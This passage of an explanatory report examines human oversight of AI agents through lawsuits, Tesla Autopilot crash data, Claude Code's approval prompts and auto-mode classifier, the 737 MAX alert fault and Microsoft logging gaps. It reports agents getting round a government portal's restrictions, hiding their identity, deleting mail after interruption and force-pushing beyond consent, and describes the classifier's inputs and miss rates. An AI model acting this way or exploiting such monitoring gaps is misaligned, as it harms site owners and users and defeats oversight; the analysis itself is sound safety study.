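The judges were also uneasy about a reading of the Act that could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. They limited the decision to the word "access" and the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. So they did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself.

If, by this reasoning, Comet's users are the ones who access Amazon, they may also be the ones who break its terms. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments below McCarthy's post where this leaves users legally. Someone who asked Comet to buy printer ink might then be held responsible because Perplexity left out a line of identification that most shoppers would never see.

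On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. Amazon claims that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). This could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on users acting through their own computers.

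Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed parts of the suit but allowed the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided the case as a whole.

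Meanwhile, Amazon has blocked another agent without waiting for a court ruling. In September 2026 it asked Meta to take Amazon out of Muse, Meta's new assistant, and blocked Muse when Meta declined. Muse's users began to see a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon made the familiar complaints that Meta had never mentioned that Muse would visit the store, and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. It also accused Muse of capturing customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords.

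The block weakens Amazon's case a little, because Amazon evidently recognised Muse even though the agent had not identified itself. It also shows why a developer might prefer to hide an agent. Websites can more easily block one that identifies itself, which can put honest developers at a disadvantage.

### How many agents identify themselves

The best available count is the AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose about their agents. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and able to carry out varied tasks with little supervision. Each also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or otherwise prominent developer. Seven experts filled in 45 fields about each agent from public documents, and a second person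 checked every entry.

| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure to users or third parties that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable user-agent string and the internet addresses they use | 7 |
| Use code and addresses designed to imitate human browsing | At least 6 |
| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 |

The first two counts come from Gizmodo, the third from the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, and the last from the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

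Websites can rely on some of these practices more than others. Any program can send any user-agent string, so the string alone proves little. A published list of addresses lets a website check that a visitor claiming to be a certain agent comes from an address on that agent's list. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and the website can verify it with the matching public key. At the end of 2025, only ChatGPT Agent used such signatures.

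The figure of 21 may be too high, because the researchers did not test the agents. An agent that identifies itself would still be counted as not disclosing if its developer had not documented this. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The true number is probably not much lower, since developers have little reason to leave good practice undocumented. The survey describes agents as they were on 31 December 2025, before Meta launched Muse.

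The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, which is a more important limit. It would not have included the agent that reached the Medicare portal or a model under evaluation at Anthropic. Even if every product in the survey signed its requests, unreleased agents could still access outsiders' systems without identifying themselves.

Identification would still have been useful in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had routed its test agents through servers that signed every request, the portal's records would have shown from the first morning that the requests came from OpenAI. This wouldn't have stopped the agent, and someone at Services Australia would still have had to look at the records. But the agency would not have depended entirely on OpenAI to find the breach and decide when to disclose it.

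### Which of the six features were present

| Feature | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations | Comet on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overrides or replaces a person's choice | Yes: it got round the agency's restrictions | Yes: the organisations had not agreed to be targets | Disputed: it followed the user's choice against Amazon's terms |
| The person was not told | Yes: OpenAI's notice came 83 days later | Yes, at the time | Partly: Amazon knew about Comet but says it could not pick out its visits |
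| Nothing cross-checks its input | Not shown | Yes, apparently: no check caught the false premise in time | Not shown |
| It resumes after being overridden | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply to the agent, though Perplexity carried on after Amazon asked it to stop |
| Its safety rests on an assumed human response | Partly: OpenAI's notice relied on someone checking a public inbox | Partly: staff had to set up the test correctly | Partly: Amazon had to spot the agent itself |
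| No working indicator reaches the person | Yes: the government's systems missed it | Not shown | Yes, by Amazon's account |

The fourth feature hardly applies, because an outsider has no control to override. The 737 MAX pilots had their trim switches and Yue could run to her computer, but Services Australia could not have paused OpenAI's agent or revoked its instructions. An outsider can only block an agent, and only if it knows the agent is there. Amazon recognised Muse within days and blocked it, while Services Australia learned of OpenAI's agent from an email twelve weeks after the visit.

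## How quickly people step in: approval prompts and driver takeover

Services Australia had no way to stop OpenAI's agent, but drivers and software developers can usually step in when an automated system makes a mistake, and companies rely on them to do so. A car may steer itself for an hour while the driver is expected to brake if it misses something. A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command. Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with an MCAS failure within four seconds. AI companies make similar assumptions, and some of these have now been tested.

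### What drivers did before Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road at all times. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a long investigation of Autopilot crashes and published its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

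Investigators reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. They excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

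For 109 of these frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds. In more than half of these crashes, the driver had more time than Boeing allowed its pilots, and only had to notice something in the road. Among 135 incidents in which the car's data showed the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

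These figures can't show how often drivers fail to step in, because they exclude drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash, because its cars mostly report those that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021 set off an airbag. But the figures do suggest that slow reflexes were not the main problem, since a driver who has ten seconds and never brakes probably wasn't looking.

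Tesla already had a system for checking that drivers were engaged, but NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting the system's criteria. A driver could therefore meet those criteria without watching the road.

In another 111 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off Autosteer by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. The drivers thought Autosteer was still steering after it had stopped, which is almost the reverse of what happened with MCAS, which kept acting when pilots wanted it to stop.

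NHTSA compared this design unfavourably with other carmakers' systems, which paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Reassertion can therefore be helpful when people know about it and want it, as drivers who have turned on lane-keeping presumably do.

### A recall by software update

Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 that covered about two million vehicles. It conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and sent out a software update with five parts:

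- an option to start Autopilot with one pull instead of two, which also made an accidental override cancel the cruise control, so that the car slowed noticeably
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls on roads other than highways
- closer monitoring just after a driver turned Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system had repeatedly cut off for inattention
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two models

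NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 25 April 2024, the date of its findings on the crashes. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That number alone doesn't show that the update failed, because the document doesn't give the distance those cars had driven or a comparable figure from before the recall.

In NHTSA's own tests, engineers covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). The single-pull option was also off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who had turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Fortune (2024) quotes Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that Tesla had tried to do the least it could.

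NHTSA also asked Tesla how it had validated the changes, including any tests with human participants, and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent. If the FAA had asked Boeing the same questions about MCAS, it might have learned about the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond.

### Driver assistance in 2026

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles had the update by late January. Regulators have since turned much of their attention to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which handles more of the driving than Autopilot but still needs a driver who is watching.

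In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its FSD investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This stage typically comes before a possible recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Investigators are examining whether the cars recognise when glare or dust has blinded their cameras, and whether they then warn the driver properly. If they don't, drivers have to notice the problem themselves.

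*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends) describes a crash on 13 October in Fairfield, California, where a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but they had not confirmed that FSD was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three other crashes, all fatal, based on partly redacted federal records.

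Tesla's own figures look much better. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD travel about 6 million miles per serious collision, compared with 2 million for Teslas driven manually with the safety features on. Drivers choose when to use FSD, so the two groups may not face the same conditions. The figures also measure the car and the driver together. If FSD seldom makes a serious mistake, its record can be good even if drivers are bad at catching the few it makes.

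Stepping in can also be a mistake. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports on one such case, though the override may not have caused the crash. A fair measure of human supervision would have to count harmful interventions as well as missed ones.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

A driver has to notice a hazard without being asked, but Claude Code by default requested the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

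The reported share of rejected requests fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, Claude's requests may have become safer, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of Claude's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each step and watch for problems instead.

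That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude itself classified the interruptions. The rates also don't measure whether users interrupted before or after any damage. Summer Yue, for example, interrupted her agent three times while it went on deleting her mail.

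Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time used the mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off.

### Why an approval rate does not measure protection

An approval rate of 93% would be right if 93% of requests deserved approval. Most requests probably do, since a coding agent spends much of its time on routine steps such as running tests. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people click without reading, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and few have a preference about a routine command.

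Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and three reviewers each reject 700 of the 10,000. All three have an approval rate of 93%.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests rejected | Dangerous requests rejected | Share of dangerous requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 7% at random | 693 | 7 | 7% |
| Understands every request but is fussy | 600 | 100 | 100% |
| Rejects only harmless commands that look alarming | 700 | 0 | 0% |

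The random reviewer rejects 7% of requests regardless of danger, so it stops only 7% of the dangerous ones. Approval rates alone can't distinguish these reviewers. Measuring how much protection each one gives requires knowing which requests are dangerous and counting how many of those the reviewer rejects.

### A study with planted commands

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

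The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, its automated replacement for approval prompts, which blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding these testers to the classifier would therefore have stopped almost no additional commands.

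Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts would probably help, but not enough, because even early on testers missed about five out of six.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no work of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company could lose its database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The classifier's 89% means little without its false alarm rate, since software that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the gap is so wide that these doubts probably don't reverse the result for plainly dangerous commands.

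### The check that replaced most prompts

Auto mode decides which actions can go ahead in roughly this order:

1. Claude can read files, and edit those inside the project, without further checks.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.
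4. If it still objects, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, so if Claude tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it up.

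Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| What the classifier judged | Number of actions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant and the least certain. It represents about nine of the 52 actions, and even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

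In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change and Claude force-pushed, overwriting the code's shared history, the classifier might treat the vague request as permission.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that attacked it with invented examples. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these figures do not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

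From 14 August 2026, auto mode was the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except for people who had set another default. Anthropic announced the change and planned a notice inside the product, so users could know that software was making decisions they used to make. ChatGPT users got no such notice when OpenAI introduced its safety router.

### Whether a person or a classifier should approve

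The best argument for human approval is that users know what they meant. The classifier's typical mistake was misjudging whether the user had consented, which a user who reads the request can settle immediately. People can take responsibility for a decision, which is one reason some laws require human oversight. A weakness in a classifier also affects everyone who uses it, while an inattentive developer endangers only the systems they can reach.

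But this argument applies only to people who read the request, and the planted commands suggest that few do. A classifier checks the fiftieth command as thoroughly as the first. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

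For routine coding, the evidence favours the classifier, but it is a poor last defence against irreversible actions. If it catches 89% of dangerous commands and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous commands gets through is 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%. At the testers' catch rate, at least one would almost certainly get through. A developer who must not lose a database should ensure that the agent's credentials don't give access to it, as Replit now does, rather than depend on anyone's approval.

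### What a test like the NTSB's would require

The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alert and to limit the harm when pilots don't respond as assumed. It also asked for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

An AI company following the same approach would first make a testable prediction about how people will behave. It might predict that users will reject 95% of commands that would delete live data. It would then need to test this with developers working on their own projects, late in a long session, when they are tired and distracted by other messages.

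Tests should also recreate how the danger would arise in real use. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer without simulating the faulty sensor, and Anthropic's vendor changed the text of a request without recreating the events that lead an agent to make it. In a real session, Claude may have spent several minutes explaining why it needs to delete something, which could make the command look reasonable. Earlier errors could instead make the user more cautious. Only a more realistic test would show which effect is stronger.

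Such a test would measure time as well as accuracy. An agent that asks permission waits for the answer, so a slow reply does no harm. Once users let it run and rely on interrupting it, delay matters, as it does when a driver must take over from the car. The company would need to know how long people take to notice and stop a wrong action, and how much the agent can do in the meantime.

Finally, the company would have to design for people who fail to step in in time. It could make a request to delete a database look different from a request to run a test, or delay the deletion so that the user can cancel it.

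### The assumed human response

Before its recall, Autopilot clearly had the fifth feature, safety that depends on an assumed human response. It relied on drivers to watch the road, but its attention check passed some who weren't watching. Claude Code's approval prompts had the same weakness, because people could approve a command without reading it. Anthropic published its bad result, the 13.6%, and changed the default, whereas Boeing recorded its slow test pilot in internal documents and kept its assumption.

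Auto mode has not fully removed the assumption. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, recommends using auto mode in isolated environments, which protects only users who set one up. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still tells people to review Claude's actions themselves. That advice depends on careful review, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to provide.

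## Warnings and logs that only some customers receive

Drivers and developers can step in only if they notice that something is wrong. The 737 MAX had an alert for the sensor fault behind both crashes. The flight display should have shown "AOA DISAGREE" whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

This alert was standard on the MAX, but a software fault made it work only on aircraft that also had the AoA indicator, an optional dial showing the angle itself. The alert is often mistaken for the optional extra. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the indicator, so the alert did not work on the rest. It did not work on either aircraft that crashed, because neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the indicator.

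### How the alert came to depend on the dial

In January 2014, a review by Boeing and its supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, produced a requirement to link the alert to the dial. Collins later asked Boeing to clarify the requirement. In November Boeing decided against the link, and Collins delivered software without it in early 2015.

Boeing then found a different bug that could make the alert appear when a sensor was giving no valid reading. Collins fixed this in July 2015 by making the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert, which meant that aircraft without the dial could never show it. Boeing tested the change, confirmed that the bug was gone and accepted it, apparently without noticing the side effect. In May 2019, Boeing publicly blamed its supplier's software, which it had tested and accepted itself.

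### What Boeing did when it found the fault

Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It reviewed the problem internally and decided that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. Boeing planned to fix the alert in 2020, in a software update for the MAX 10, and an employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

In October 2017 a Boeing employee argued for a bulletin telling pilots "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a routine notice to airlines, because the fault was not considered a safety issue and pilots had no procedure for it. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it. In August 2018 the company supplied Lion Air with a manual that still described and pictured a working alert.

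Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after Lion Air 610 crashed. Its bulletin to pilots on 6 November 2018 listed the alert as a sign of false AoA data, but only on aircraft with the optional dial. A careful reader could infer that the alert didn't work on other aircraft. By then Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

Boeing now brought the repair forward and sent Collins new requirements on 14 November. The FAA certified the software on 25 February 2019. At that pace, a repair begun in August 2017 could have been ready before the end of that year. Only one aircraft had left Boeing with the new software when the FAA grounded the MAX in March.

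Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety. But the FAA's acting head told the committee that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft Boeing built. So for more than a year, Boeing had knowingly delivered aircraft that did not match their type certificate.

### What a working alert could have done

The alert could not have stopped MCAS, and it did not mention MCAS or tell pilots what to do. Boeing argued that the alert might only have directed pilots to the airspeed and altitude warnings, which the Lion Air crews already had, but acknowledged that it would help pilots understand the effects of a failed sensor. On Lion Air 610, the sensor readings differed by about 21 degrees from lift-off, so the alert should have appeared well before MCAS first activated. It would have given the crew a single explanation for the shaking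 control column and the conflicting airspeed readings, but they would still have had to guess that a bad sensor could also move the stabilizer.

The alert would probably have meant more to the Ethiopian crew, because Boeing had by then issued a bulletin linking false AoA readings to nose-down trim. It might have helped them identify the problem sooner, but it could not have re-trimmed the aircraft.

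The angle-of-attack (AoA) Disagree alert could have helped most in Jakarta the night before the Lion Air crash, by directing the mechanics to the AoA sensors instead of the air-pressure system. But the captain would have had to report the alert, and he had not reported that the control column was shaking.

A broken alert can also be worse than none, because a pilot who has read that a message appears when the sensors disagree may reasonably take its absence to mean they agree. KNKT pointed out that crews had no way of knowing the message could not appear.

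### The email log that cost extra

Boeing had not intended to make the alert depend on a purchase, but Microsoft deliberately charged more for one of its most useful security logs. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and read mail at 22 organisations. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers had forged login credentials with a stolen Microsoft key, and concluded that avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed the intrusion.

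The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its licence included a log that tracks access to mailboxes, and its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual activity. The rule produced several alerts on 16 June. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion itself, then found the other 21 affected organisations.

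The Commerce Department's cheaper licence did not include this log. Microsoft notified the department on 23 June and at first dated the theft to 21 June, but later records showed that the hackers had had access since 6 June.

| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Had the mailbox-access log | Yes | No |
| First known access | 13 June | 6 June |
| Learned of the intrusion | 16 June, from its own alerts | 23 June, from Microsoft |
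| Delay | 3 days | 17 days |

Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for Commerce after the intrusion, but it recorded only later activity. Microsoft had not collected the earlier data for customers without the licence, so Commerce could not buy it afterwards. British victims also lacked the log, which limited how far the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could check Microsoft's account of earlier activity. CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* advised organisations on using this type of log record to find similar intrusions, but customers on cheaper licences had no such records to search.

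Price was only part of the difference between State and Commerce. State's staff also had three years' experience of investigating unusual mailbox access. The log is huge, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. The Board thought smaller ones would struggle to do so. If Commerce had bought the same licence but never looked at the log, it would have learned of the intrusion no sooner, though it could have established afterwards what the hackers had read.

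Some victims who received warnings from Microsoft dismissed them as spam. Microsoft's first message to Congressman Don Bacon asked him to change his password, and he thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the message's link, but only learned that someone had broken into his account when the FBI contacted him a month later.

### What Microsoft changed

In July 2023, after discussions with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Microsoft announced wider access to its logs in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. Redmondmag's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023) quotes the terms for the standard version of Purview Audit, the service that holds these logs.

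| | Standard, before | Premium | Standard, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of email access | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than 30 other types of record | No | Yes | Yes |
| How long Microsoft keeps records by default | 90 days | 1 year | 180 days |

The change took a while to reach customers. The following May, *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024), a post on Microsoft's security blog, still described 30 of the additional logs as ones standard customers "will be able to access".

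Longer retention matters because victims often discover an intrusion late. After the 2023 attack, Microsoft told customers to check their records back to April 2021. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), calculated that customers on the cheaper E3 licence could look back only to June 2023, and those on the more expensive E5 only to September 2022. Unless they had been saving copies elsewhere, even E5 customers could check less than half the period. The new 180-day limit would not have closed that gap.

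The board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge. The argument for this is strongest in intrusions like this one, where customers had to pay extra for the logs they needed to detect their provider's mistake.

### Copilot's missing entries

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's files. When it opens a file for someone, the audit log should record which file it was. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that the log sometimes didn't. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that a user who worded a request in a certain way could get a summary of a file without leaving a record of it. He found the gap by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, and concluded that other users could have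 caused it by accident.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed it about a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test after the fix and found that the log now included the file names.

Korman says Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told him on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose it. Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE, a public reference number for a security flaw, because the fix would be automatic and customers did not need to act. heise online's *AI assistant* likewise reports that Microsoft did not inform the affected customers or the public.

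This is close to the reasoning at Boeing, where the lack of a procedure for pilots to follow counted against sending a bulletin. The reasoning is poor in both cases, because people also use warnings to interpret other information. Microsoft's fix corrected new entries, but a hospital or law firm still had months of old records that might be incomplete. A hospital that later needed to establish who had opened a patient's file would have to know not to rely on those records.

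Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a departing employee used Copilot to open a secret file, then finds no record of it.

| Chance that the log records such an access | Chance that the employee opened the file, given no record |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 0%, because the employee knew how to avoid it | 20% |

These numbers are invented. An empty record nearly clears the employee if the log is reliable, but it may be no evidence of innocence if the log has the flaw. A company that doesn't know about the flaw will still treat the employee as cleared.

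### Records of changes to agents

A similar gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) tested the administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation said it logged by default. In August and September 2025, four of these actions left no record: changing how an agent checks users' identity, changing the settings for its detailed logging, sharing the agent with colleagues and publishing a new version.

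The second of these matters most, because someone could have turned off the log of an agent's conversations without leaving a record of the change. Microsoft restored all four by October, but in later tests Datadog found that two again appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce this. Datadog sells software that monitors such logs, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but Microsoft had confirmed the original problem.

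### Withheld by price, or broken

| Indicator or record | Why some customers lacked it | Could they have known? |
|---|---|---|
| AoA indicator on the 737 MAX | They had not bought the option | Yes |
| AoA disagree alert | A software fault | No: the manual described it as working |
| Microsoft's mailbox-access log, before the change | Their licence did not include it | Yes, from the terms of the licence |
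| File names in Copilot's audit log | A flaw in Copilot | Only from outside researchers: Bargury, then Korman |
| Changes to agents in Copilot Studio | A logging fault | Only by testing, as Datadog did |

Customers who lack an indicator because of its price can at least plan for its absence. An airline without the AoA dial could train its pilots accordingly, and a company without the email log could buy other monitoring. But many buyers won't understand what they have declined until they need it, so a known gap can still cause serious harm. A provider that discovers a broken indicator has a clearer duty to tell its customers, because they are relying on something that doesn't work.

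These logs mainly involve the last of the six features of MCAS, the lack of a working indicator. A missing log entry doesn't override anyone's choice, and Copilot was doing what its user had asked. The missing entry becomes dangerous when something else fails and the people responsible can't see it.

### Why a log is not an alert

The AoA alert was meant to appear in front of the pilots after ten seconds. The State Department's rule came about as close to that as a log can, and it worked only because the department had built it in advance and had staff to respond. Even so, the hackers had already been in its mailboxes for about three days, and their access continued until 20 June. If an agent can delete a database in seconds, a log would mostly help with finding out what was lost. That is still useful, as it was for the Codex user who turned on detailed logging and could at least identify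 which model had answered.

Fuller logs also create risks. Microsoft's audit log records that a Copilot conversation took place and, according to Microsoft's documentation, which application it happened in, such as Word or Teams. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, the log leaves out the text of the question and answer to protect privacy and security. Employees may ask an assistant about an illness or a dispute with their manager, and a log that stored every word would give administrators access to this sensitive material.

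Administrators can get the text through separate legal and compliance tools. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that these records can make lawsuits more burdensome. The other side may demand to see a file if the records show that Copilot consulted it, even briefly.

A list of files shows what an assistant opened, but it rarely explains why an agent did something. To find out whether an agent had lost an instruction such as Summer Yue's, an investigator would need the conversation itself and probably the summary that replaced it. Keeping that text separate from the general log, with tighter access and a fixed deletion date, would better protect privacy, but it would help only if the investigation began before that date.

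## Normal accident theory: complexity, coupling or neither

The 737 MAX's alert for disagreeing sensors failed because fixing one bug had a side effect that Boeing apparently missed. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies have so many hidden connections like this one, and leave so little time to deal with trouble, that serious accidents will eventually happen however hard people try to prevent them. If the MCAS crashes were accidents of this kind, better engineering could not have ruled them out, and the same might be true of accidents involving AI agents.

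### Perrow's grid

Perrow sorts systems by how their parts interact and how much slack they have. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) quotes his definitions of linear and complex interactions. Linear interactions are "expected" and "familiar", and visible even when unplanned. Complex interactions are unfamiliar or unexpected, and people either cannot see them or cannot immediately understand them.

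Coupling is tight when one event quickly and automatically leads to the next, and loose when people have time to step in. Perrow's encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists signs of each, including these:

| Property | Signs of it | Signs of its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Complex interactions | Shared connections, feedback loops, indirect information | Dedicated connections, few feedback loops, direct information |
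| Tight coupling | No room for delay, a fixed sequence, only safeguards that designers planned | Room for delay, a flexible order, substitutes that people happen to find |

The two properties are separate, so they form a grid with four parts:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant, large aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Vocational school | University |

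Complex interactions and tight coupling are dangerous together because a failure can spread before anyone understands it. A dam is tightly coupled, so its failure may be impossible to contain, but the failure is easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled enough to find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Perrow also distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component-failure accident, one failure leads to others in a predictable way. In a system accident, two or more failures interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and that procedures and training did not cover. He also calls these "normal accidents" because the possibility is built into the system, although they are rare.

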